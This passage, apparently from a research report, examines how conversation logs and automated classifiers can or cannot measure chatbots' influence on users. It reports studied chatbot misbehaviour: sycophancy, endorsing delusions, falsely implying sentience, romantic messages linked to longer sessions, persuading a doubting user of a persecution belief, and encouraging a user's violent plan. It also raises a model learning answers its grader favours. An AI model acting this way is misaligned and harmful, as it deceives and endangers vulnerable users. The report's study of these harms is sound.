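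Estimated rates of common behaviour are much less sensitive to classifier errors than those of rare behaviour. If the classifier in Anthropic's guidance study had a much higher false positive rate of 5%, with 90% sensitivity, correcting for its errors would lower the sycophancy rate for relationship advice only from 25% to 23.5%, but would lower the overall rate from 9% to 4.7%.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

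Sharma and colleagues publish narrow 95% confidence intervals. Their method, the Wilson score interval, would give a range of about 0.072% to 0.081% for the 0.076% figure. This range describes how much the figure would vary if Anthropic drew another random sample from the same week and ran the same classifier on it. It doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier would make the same kinds of mistakes on the new sample. In the hypothetical case above, the true rate of 0.029% is far outside the interval, and adding more conversations would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

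Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that also includes uncertainty about the classifier's errors. With millions of machine-labelled conversations, the width of this interval depends almost entirely on how many conversations people have labelled. In one of their examples, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate gives a raw rate of 30%, all of which could be false positives. It takes about 200 human labels to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width would be useless for a behaviour found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

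Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates. The severe rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and even that reading depends on the false positive rate, which nobody has measured well enough.

### How large are the errors in practice?

Some 2026 studies of delusional conversations measured their classifiers' errors. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label 391,562 messages from 19 people's chat histories. Human raters made 280 randomly chosen checks, ten for each type of behaviour, and confirmed only 19 of the classifier's 49 flags. The classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the messages that people had judged not to show the behaviour in question.

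The researchers also read every message that the classifier had flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 82 of 133 for violent thoughts and 69 of 81 for suicidal ones. Publishing the raw count for violent thoughts would have overstated the confirmed number by 62%. They recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions from such classifiers.

These error rates don't apply to Claude's ordinary traffic. The 19 histories were full of strange and emotional material that was hard to classify, whereas most Claude conversations are about things like code. But the conversations that passed Sharma and colleagues' screening are presumably more like the 19 histories.

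People also disagree with each other about these cases. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the check by Moore and colleagues, kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the classifier and the human majority, so the classifier did almost as well as another person might have. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports similar difficulty in deciding whether a message endorsed a delusion. Kappa among its human raters was 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages, and the classifier's precision was 75% and 67%, respectively.

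Some apparent classifier error therefore comes from ambiguity in the question. Sharma and colleagues used only one human rater, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 26% disagreement came from Opus's errors.

### Role-play, summaries and Claude grading Claude

Role-play can cause false positives. A message like "I submit to you, Master" could be sincere, or part of a game or story. Sharma and colleagues' instructions exclude role-play that the user knows to be role-play, at least for reality distortion potential, but the classifier still has to recognise it. One cluster rated moderate for vulnerability consisted of long stories about suicidal or abused characters, whose personal significance to the users was unclear, according to the cluster's summary. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their classifier to separate role-play from sincere statements.

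Even rare mistakes in rating role-play could distort the severe rate. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), one classifier labelled 3.0%, 9.3% and 7.6% of conversations in three public chat collections as role-play. If a classifier wrongly rated one in a hundred role-play conversations as severe, it would add 0.03 percentage points to the severe rate in the first collection and 0.093 in the second, which is more than the 0.076% found on Claude.

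Excluding all role-play would leave out some real cases of influence. One person Moore and colleagues studied was writing a screenplay with a chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings for it.

The descriptions of what happened in flagged conversations may also be inaccurate. During development, Sharma and colleagues noticed that cluster summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts and sometimes appeared to contradict the ratings. Because the team counted patterns by cluster, one wrong phrase in a summary could misdescribe every conversation in that cluster. The finding that excessive validation caused distortion more often than fabrication did would probably hold despite a few such errors.

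The rates may also be biased because Claude 4.5 models did all the screening and rating, and about 97% of the conversations were with a Claude 4.5 model. If Anthropic's training led these models to treat a certain kind of reassurance as appropriate, they may both write it and fail to flag it, which would make the published rates too low. The rates could also be too high if training made the models too quick to flag ordinary warmth.

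The problem is more serious in the guidance study, where a separate instance of Claude graded practice answers during training and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results afterwards. Some of the fall in sycophancy between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could come from the new model giving answers that Claude rates highly, whether or not people would find them less sycophantic. Anthropic says it checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. It would also help to have another company's model grade the same answers.

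### Can anyone compare two companies?

Companies mostly use their own classifiers and definitions. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three of them studied the work tasks in conversations. Anthropic used Claude to sort conversations into a hierarchy that its own researchers built from a US government list of occupational tasks. Microsoft used GPT-4o and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini, both with a broader set of work activities from the same list. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the companies' usage reports also cover different populations, products and periods. These differences make it hard to compare companies even on how often people ask for help with spreadsheets, and comparing them on emotional attachment will be harder.

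Sharma and colleagues published their full prompts so that others can apply the same definitions elsewhere. Researchers have already moved other classifiers between collections. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), researchers tested their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations before Anthropic ran them on 249,834 conversations with Claude. The trial checked whether the questions sorted conversations into meaningfully different groups, which is a weaker test than checking their accuracy.

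Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, measured the accuracy of classifiers published by OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran the classifiers on 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and compared 194 of the results with human labels. Anthropic's classifier, which separates work, coursework and personal use, agreed well with the human labels (kappa = 0.82). Agreement was lower (kappa = 0.55) for OpenAI's classifier, which sorts conversations into asking, doing and expressing.

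The classifier had trouble mostly with the "expressing" label. Only 35% of the conversations it labelled "expressing" were correctly labelled, although it found 78% of those that should have been. By the end of the period, it gave roughly a fifth of conversations this label. If its error rates were the same across the whole collection, the true share would be about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the raw share as an upper limit. They found that most of the "expressing" conversations mixed a personal disclosure with a practical request, as Ruth's does. Such conversations are especially relevant to questions about influence.

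Shared prompts also can't remove differences between users. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* classified about 29% of conversations in two of its collections, and 57% in the third, as containing requests for advice or recommendations.

### Do comparisons survive the errors?

Comparisons can still be informative when the absolute rates are wrong. If a classifier makes mistakes equally often on two subjects, subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false positives. The remaining difference is somewhat too small, but it has the right sign.

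False positives probably don't explain most of the gap that Sharma and colleagues found between conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8% flagged) and those about software development (under 1%). The classifier can't have wrongly flagged more than 1% of the software conversations, because it flagged fewer than that in total. If it was wrong equally often about relationships and lifestyle, at least seven of the eight percentage points are real.

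A classifier may well be wrong more often about relationships than about code. Requests to fix code seldom look like distorted beliefs, while conversations about partners include many borderline cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that unequal error rates can badly distort a comparison. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology exam questions, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

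The gap between relationships and software would disappear only if the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of relationship conversations. That is possible, since Moore and colleagues measured a rate of 12% on much stranger material, but it would be a serious failure. The gap between relationships at 8% and healthcare at 5% is much less certain. Fiedler recommends measuring the classifier's errors separately for each model being compared, and the same reasoning applies to subjects and companies. Sharma and colleagues' 50 human-rated conversations are too few to measure errors separately for each group.

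## What do logs obtained from users, without the company, add?

Outsiders can't recheck the labels in a company's analysis without the conversations, which the company holds. But users can access their own chats, and researchers can ask for them. Researchers can also follow a person from one conversation to the next and ask what happened afterwards. However, this method doesn't give them a random sample of users.

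### Four ways to get real chats

Outsiders have used public collections of chat logs, exports from people's own accounts, paid data panels, and chats released by people who say a chatbot harmed them. This list excludes logs that courts and regulators can demand.

The best-known public collection is WildChat. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users had to agree to share their transcripts and IP addresses. They couldn't create accounts, and the chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions (*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, 2025). The original release contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 (*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, 2026). LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size, comes from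 two demonstration sites that together offered 25 models (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026).

Anyone can download and read these collections, which makes them very useful for testing classifiers. They are much less useful for studying influence. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) warns that WildChat probably over-represents people interested in technology. WildChat's users also knew that others would read what they typed, so people had little reason to discuss their relationships there.

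WildChat also makes it hard to follow anyone over time, because it identifies users only by a scrambled version of their IP address, which several people may share and which may change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.6 million such "users" in a later, larger release. Nearly 95% of them had a single conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

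Other public collections contain chats that users published as links. *ShareChat* (2025) notes that these users did not know researchers were watching, but they probably shared only conversations they thought appropriate or valuable. Over 70% of its conversations are with ChatGPT and fewer than 1% are with Claude.

Exports come from people's ordinary accounts. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and the company must respond within a month. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) interprets the right as covering what users entered and its metadata, but not what the company observed or inferred about them. On that reading, much usage telemetry would stay with the company. The ChatGPT exports that Karnam's team requested included the answers each user had rated.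 OpenAI also lets users outside Europe export their data, so researchers can collect the same files where the GDPR doesn't apply.

In a paid panel, a company recruits people to sell their data and passes it to researchers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a panel of 2,626 people in the United States, with more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. It studied confusion, not influence, by looking for users who repeated a question or asked for clarification. Unlike a single company's logs, a panel can cover several companies' chatbots. That would help researchers study users who treat one chatbot's agreement as confirmation of another's, although only about 3,000 of the 84,000 conversations analysed in the paper were with Gemini.

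### People who say a chatbot harmed them

From September 2025 to January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran a survey inviting people to describe their experiences with chatbots and upload their chats. They advertised it on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. They got more chat histories from the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their cases, and the journalists' reporting corroborated the events in the chats.

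The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 remaining histories contain delusional thinking.

One participant accounts for 31% of the 391,562 messages and three account for 57%, while five participants supplied only one conversation each. Most messages with a known model involved GPT-4o.

The team read samples from all the logs and drafted 53 codes for types of behaviour, then revised them and cut the number to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Each has a definition with examples of what does and doesn't count. The code for a user's violent thoughts, for instance, requires an explicit wish or plan to hurt someone and excludes fiction, video games and anger at the chatbot.

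The classifier scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, taking the three previous messages into account. A message generally needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

The table shows some of the most important codes. The percentages are averages across participants, so the heaviest users don't dominate them. The last column shows how many of the classifier's flags human reviewers confirmed in a sample.

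| Behaviour | Average share of that speaker's messages | Participants with at least 5 such messages | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot raised themes such as awakening or consciousness | 41.7% | 19 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 19 | 9 of 12 |
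| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| User treated the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 19 | 10 of 13 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 18 | 8 of 12 |
| User expressed romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 | 9 of 12 |

The checks are small, but they suggest that the figures for sentience and for the chatbot's romantic interest are fairly sound and that the figure for grand significance is much too high. The results also depend on whether rates are calculated across all messages or averaged across participants. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, about a fifth of everything they wrote, but the average participant's rate was 9.1% because such messages were concentrated among heavy users.

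Moore and colleagues then asked whether some behaviours were followed by longer conversations. For each code they fitted a regression:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (behaviour present) + c × (position in the conversation)

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

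This could mean that romance and claims of sentience keep people talking, which would be serious for a company that profits from use, or that people who are already deeply involved both write love messages and stay longer. The regression also has no separate baseline for each participant, so it would give a similar result if the romantic participants had longer conversations about everything. It shows a pattern in what users and chatbots did (rung 3), but not that the chatbot's words caused the long sessions.

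The findings on crises depend on even fewer people. Only three participants sent at least five of the 69 confirmed messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and only two sent at least five of the 82 expressing violent ones. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged or facilitated violence, a third and 17%. Human reviewers confirmed only three of the ten flags they checked for each kind of facilitation, so the facilitation rates are very uncertain. The individual exchanges are still alarming. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot told him to try resurrecting her first and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", to do it with her beside him.

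The long histories are most valuable for showing how a spiral develops. One participant started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another got the chatbot to write a ritual message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Rating each conversation separately would miss much of either story.

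Some cases also complicate Anthropic's conclusion that users mostly bring the beliefs and Claude goes along with them. One person came to believe, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another presented articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that the chatbot wasn't sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. Both cases involved chatbots other than Anthropic's, and it is unknown how common such cases are, but they show that a chatbot sometimes introduces a false belief or defends one when the user doubts it.

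These logs can't show how common such spirals are. Researchers could have recruited these 19 people whether spirals happened to one user in a hundred or one in a million. Users who still believe what the chatbot told them are unlikely to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so the sample may also leave out the least resolved cases.

There is also no comparison group, so a chatbot affirming the user in 65% of its messages doesn't show that affirmation contributed to the delusions. It may have affirmed users who had no delusions just as often. Researchers could check this by applying the same codes to the chats of equally heavy users who never had a delusional episode. They could look for these users among ordinary people who have donated their chat histories.

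Researchers can also use the logs to test newer chatbots in conversations that have already gone wrong, which test writers would find hard to invent. *DelusionEval* (2026) took 589 distinct conversation histories from 18 people who reported spirals and had newer chatbots continue them. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of the spirals. This is evidence about the AI's behaviour (rung 1).

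### The same people over months and years

Karnam and colleagues studied people with no particular complaint about ChatGPT. They recruited 300 users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Donors received $5 for their conversations and $2 for a survey. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. They supplied about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

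These histories contain longer conversations and cover more time than WildChat's. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of WildChat's most active users. The donors averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation and had been active for 714 days, while the WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges and had been active for 333 days.

GPT-4o labelled the exchanges. In May 2024, when OpenAI released that model, about 40% of the donors treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month. By mid-2025 nearly 70% did, though such exchanges still made up only 9.1% of the average donor's total, up from 5.7%. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from 30% to about 60%. The rate at which users addressed it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%, which suggests that ChatGPT's behaviour changed more than theirs did.

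The result closest to influence is about what the researchers call *steering*. A reply counts as an attempt at steering if it ends with a question or suggestion, and the attempt succeeds if the user goes along. For example, it would succeed if Ruth accepted ChatGPT's offer to draft a message to Daniel. The share of conversations in which donors went along at least once rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50%.

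That is a large change in how users respond in the chat (rung 3), but ChatGPT was also making more suggestions. Users would have followed more of them even if they accepted the same fraction as before, so the increase doesn't mean that people became four times as easy to lead. Over the whole period, donors followed about 43% of ChatGPT's leads. Many of the leads they followed may have been harmless, since answering a request for more information also counts as following one. When people checked the classifier, it was right 75% of the time.

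Monthly averages can also change because different people are active, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each person with their earlier self. Among 449 users, the share of conversations classified as "expressing" (sharing feelings or reflections) rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share rose for 81% of users. The classifier overuses that label, so the raw shares are too high, but the rise can't be due to new users.

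Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't tell whether people confided more in ChatGPT over time because they learned that doing so gets better answers or because ChatGPT became more conversational and drew more out of them. Their comparison also includes only people with at least 30 conversations spanning a year, which leaves out anyone who tried confiding in ChatGPT, disliked it and soon left. The figures may therefore exaggerate how much a typical new user would come to confide.

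### Who is missing?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan because earlier donation studies covered Europe and the United States, and public collections over-represent technical users. Companies include people in these countries in their reports, but they group them into broad categories and sometimes guess their gender from their names.

The most common topics differed by country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil and didn't reach the top 15 topics in any other country studied. People in Nigeria and Pakistan also asked religious questions, and Anthropic's guidance study gives reason to watch for sycophancy on that subject.

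Limiting a study to English matters even more for research on influence, because it excludes a larger share of personal conversations than of practical ones. In India, 89% of conversations in which users delegated a task were in English, compared with 69% of expressive conversations, though most of this gap comes from differences in topic. Moore and colleagues excluded conversations in other languages, and Sharma and colleagues checked their main classifier only on English conversations.

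The four-country sample also has gaps. Its 1,252 participants came from Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks. Two-thirds were men, rising to more than three-quarters in India and Pakistan. Many were students, and few had salaried office jobs. People who use AI through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini do not appear.

Every donation study also depends on people's willingness to let strangers read their chats. Someone embarrassed by their attachment to a chatbot may not share those chats for $5. A low rate of attachment among donors would therefore be weak evidence that attachment is rare among users. A rise in attachment within the same donors is more convincing, because their willingness to share doesn't explain why their later chats differ from their earlier ones.

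### What did the user do next?

Even a complete chat history may end before the event that matters. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) looked for evidence that chatbots had persuaded people to buy things or decide against buying them. Buying a hotel room is a simpler outcome than leaving a partner, and users have little reason to hide it.

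Tannenbaum found that someone wanted help with a purchase in 67 of 317 conversations. In 52 of those, the chatbot suggested options or places to buy. Users wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 conversations, sending 47 messages in total. They asked about prices, locations and cancellation terms, and one rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. Nobody said they had bought something, would buy it or had given up on buying.

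These zeros are consistent with all 67 people buying something afterwards, or none of them. In a survey by the marketing company Semrush that Tannenbaum cites, 57.5% of American adults who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. That figure counts anyone who remembers ever doing so, and some would have bought the product anyway, but it shows how much buying can happen after a chat ends.

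Tannenbaum, the sole author, has a commercial interest. He founded Aiso, which helps brands measure and improve how visible they are in AI answers, and the conversations came from its private database. His conclusion that chats don't reveal sales does little to promote AI marketing, but it concerns a measurement problem relevant to what Aiso sells. More obvious weaknesses are that an AI assistant did all the labelling without an independent human check, and that 50 of the 67 cases were about accommodation, travel or leisure. The study is good evidence that these records lacked outcomes, but a poor guide to exactly how often other chat records lack them.

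Tannenbaum suggests recruiting people when they start looking for a product and contacting them later. The same design would suit relationship advice. Researchers could ask Ruth whether she sent the message, whether she left and whether she had already decided to. Her answers would fill in much of what her log leaves out, though she might be wrong about what she would have done without the chatbot.

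### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Who is included | Links one person's chats? | Can researchers add a survey? | Can others recheck the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections such as WildChat | Visitors to free demonstration sites who agree to share | Poorly, through IP addresses | No, users are anonymous | Yes, anyone can read the text |
| Account exports | Mostly paid online workers willing to share | Yes, often over years | Yes | Usually labels only; sometimes text on application |
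| Paid panels | People who opt in for payment | Yes, over four months for Wang and colleagues | Probably, with the panel company's help | The research team restricts access to the text |
| People reporting harm | Those able and willing to come forward | Yes, for most | Yes, and interviews | Labels, but not the full text |

Stronger privacy protections can rule out some of these options. For the ChatGPT donations in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), researchers kept no link between participants and their histories, so participants couldn't have their data deleted later, and nobody could match a new survey to the old chats.

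Donated data can serve more than one study. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the collection behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* to examine what ChatGPT remembers about people, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used the four-country collection to study health privacy. But Karnam and colleagues don't share their data with third parties and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a further analysis of the 19 harmed users' chats, the researchers are releasing labels without the messages' text or timestamps. Others can use those labels to repeat the calculations, but they can't check whether messages labelled delusional really were, which is the main source of doubt.

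Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered publishing the conversations they collected, as WildChat does, but decided against it because several years of a person's conversations can identify them even without a name. They are releasing a label for every conversation, and academics can apply to read a subset of the text if they agree not to identify anyone or share it. With that access, another team could recheck the "expressing" label on the conversations behind the 13.7-point rise.

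## Can conversation logs show that the AI changed anyone's mind?

Suppose researchers had Ruth's complete chat history, with every label correct, and she told them in a survey that she left Daniel five weeks later. They would know what the chatbot wrote and what she did, but not whether she left because of the chatbot.

### The outcome that nobody sees

The causal effect of an AI on a person is the difference between what happens with the AI and what would have happened to the same person without it. Only one of the two occurs, so nobody can directly observe the effect on any one person. Researchers can usually only estimate an average effect by comparing groups of people.

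Here is an invented example. Of the users who ask a chatbot about leaving their partner, 10% leave within a month. Of the users who don't ask, 2% leave. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot raised the rate by eight percentage points. But people who ask whether to leave are mostly people whose relationships are already in trouble. Suppose that 9% of them would have left anyway. The eight points then divide like this:

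observed difference = effect of the AI + difference that existed anyway

(10% − 2%) = (10% − 9%) + (9% − 2%)

The chatbot's effect is one percentage point. The other seven come from *confounding*, because trouble at home makes people more likely both to ask and to leave. The logs don't contain the 9%, the share of people who asked but would have left even without the chatbot. If that figure were 10%, the chatbot would have had no average effect, and if it were 12%, the chatbot would have kept some couples together. The logs would be the same in all three cases. A company with a hundred million users could measure the 10% and the 2% very precisely and still be unable to work out the 9% from its logs.

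Even a correct average doesn't show how many people the chatbot influenced. An effect of one percentage point could mean that the chatbot persuaded one asker in every hundred to leave and affected nobody else. It could also mean that the chatbot persuaded four in every hundred to leave and three to stay, which would be much more worrying.

### Pushback, and a rise that nobody can explain

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, and in 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic thinks pressure from the user causes the difference, because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and Claude hears only the user's side. In this case the user would be influencing the AI, but the problem of confounding is the same.

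The most obvious confounder is the subject of the conversation, but it probably explains little of the nine-percentage-point gap. Relationship conversations had an unusually high rate of sycophancy, and users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If pushback made no difference within relationship conversations or within the rest, Anthropic's figures imply that the mix of subjects would produce a gap of only about one percentage point.

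Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. One of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude holds its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if someone challenges it. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, which gives Claude more opportunities to flatter.

Researchers could test this claim without involving users. They could take one conversation, add either a message that pushes back or a neutral one, and have Claude continue each version many times, but they can't repeat Ruth's month this way.

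A second pattern comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users shared through Claude's feedback buttons. Sharma and colleagues found that the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They say their data don't support attributing the rise to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic released around that time. Different kinds of people may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

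If more people in crisis had begun pressing the feedback buttons, the share would have risen even if Claude treated them exactly as before. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the 2024 opening messages to the 2025 models and the 2025 messages to the 2024 models. If the newer models' replies to the old messages were flagged more often, that would show that the models had changed, though it would still be only rung 1 evidence.

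### When users blame the AI

The users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me", "I should have listened to my own intuition") know what they had planned to say and how they normally write to their partner, which no researcher does. If they say that a message didn't sound like them, Claude almost certainly changed what their partner read. Their regret is weaker evidence that Claude influenced their decision to send anything, because they might have written something just as angry on their own. People who regret a message also have a motive to blame whoever drafted it.

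A few believable cases of users expressing regret are enough to show that Claude sometimes changes what people do, but they can't show how often, because many users never come back to say how things went.

The order of the messages can make a case more convincing. If Ruth had begun by saying that she intended to stay, argued with the chatbot for an hour, and ended by announcing that she would leave, that would be much better evidence of influence than "you're right". But most of the people in Sharma and colleagues' reality distortion clusters already held the belief when they came to the AI, so their logs often show a belief growing stronger rather than a change of mind.

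### What Facebook's data could not do

An analyst with detailed data could try to remove the confounding by comparing people who asked about leaving with people who didn't ask but were the same age, used the chatbot equally often and had also complained about their partners. This works only if, among people who look alike in the data, those who asked were no more likely than the others to have left anyway. Statisticians call this assumption *unconfoundedness*, and the analyst can't test it with the data.

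Advertising researchers can check how well such methods work because Facebook also runs randomised experiments. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 of them, with 500 million user observations. Facebook randomly assigned each user to a test group, who could see a campaign's ads, or a control group, who could not. Comparing the two groups gave a trustworthy estimate of the ads' effect. The researchers then set aside the control group and compared users in the test group who had seen the ads with those who hadn't, adjusting for differences between them. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used. Most of the errors were overestimates.

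In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried again with 663 experiments, more than 5,000 facts about each user, and deep learning. The facts included users' interests, their recent actions on the advertiser's website and Facebook's predictions of how they would respond to ads. One of the two methods, propensity score matching, compares people who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, also predicts who will buy, then estimates any link between seeing the ad and buying that the predictions don't account for.

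The table gives the median *lift*, which is the percentage by which the ads increased an action among people who saw them.

| Action | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

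Even the better method gave a median effect on late steps nearly five times the experimental one. Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, and people who spend more time online see more ads and shop more there. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistical models. In the earlier study, they calculated that for some campaigns the missing information would have to explain more than everything they already knew about the users.

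The size of these errors doesn't carry over to chatbots, since an ad for shoes is very different from advice about a marriage. Whether someone asks a chatbot about leaving a marriage depends on what has been happening at home. The company may have no record of that for people who never ask, which makes it worse off than Facebook in this respect.

The company is better off than Facebook in another respect, if it compares users who got different replies. Everything the model responded to is in the conversation and the instructions and stored information that came with it, and chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the company generated a hundred replies to Ruth's message and 40 of them called Daniel a gaslighter. Whether she got one of those was then roughly a matter of chance, with odds of about 40%. After estimating the odds this way for many conversations, the company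 could compare people who happened to get such a reply with people who didn't. Facebook couldn't do this, because ad platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction that decides who sees an ad. The method would need the exact model and settings that produced the original reply, and it would measure the effect of a single reply, not a long conversation. The company would also have to find out what people did afterwards.

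### Releases, outages and withdrawals

In a *natural experiment*, an outside event changes who is exposed to something, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) gives the example of the Super Bowl, the American football final. People are more likely to see its ads if their local team has done well, but advertisers plan those ads nationally, many months earlier. People in one city can therefore see more of a brand's ads than people elsewhere without having liked the brand more beforehand. The paper warns that natural experiments take work to find and may not fit the question someone wants to answer.

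Changes in conversations after a model release may not be due to the new model, even though millions of people get it on the same day. If users can choose when to switch, the keenest will switch first. Publicity may also bring in new users, and the company may change the app at the same time. A convincing study would follow the same people before and after the release and compare them with people whose model didn't change. Karnam's team found that successful steering rose among long-term ChatGPT users after GPT-4o came out, but the study had no such comparison group, so some of the rise could be due to people getting used to ChatGPT.

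Users can't choose when outages happen, so researchers could compare people who tried to open a chatbot during an outage with people who tried at the same hour a week earlier. However, someone who gets no answer at ten in the evening may ask again at midnight or try another chatbot. Outages would therefore be more useful for studying whether people send an angry message that night than whether they end a relationship.

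*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which users reported reactions resembling grief after the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. The company chose the date, so it is implausible that a sudden rise in sadness among users led to the removal. The reports are therefore good evidence that losing the feature distressed people and that their attachment to it was real. They provide little evidence about how the attachment formed or what these users' lives would have been like if they had never had the app.

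In all of these cases, researchers would need to measure beliefs or actions the same way before and after the event, which chat records alone rarely allow.

### Pairing logs with a trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, a survey and a month-long randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes all three, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full.

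To analyze ordinary use, OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The 25 classifiers checked for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "sweetie". The team concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with heavy users, who were among the 1,000 most active on at least one day of the study.

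Heavy users showed more emotional cues on every classifier, and on some the rate was more than double. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mainly spoke English showed most of the cues rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and in over half of conversations for a few people. When Phang and colleagues followed heavy users over time, most changed little or showed fewer cues, while a small group showed more. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused these changes.

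The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website and got 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The researchers could match survey answers to classifier results for only about 400 people. Among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional cues in their chats, so the classifiers were detecting something that users also reported about themselves.

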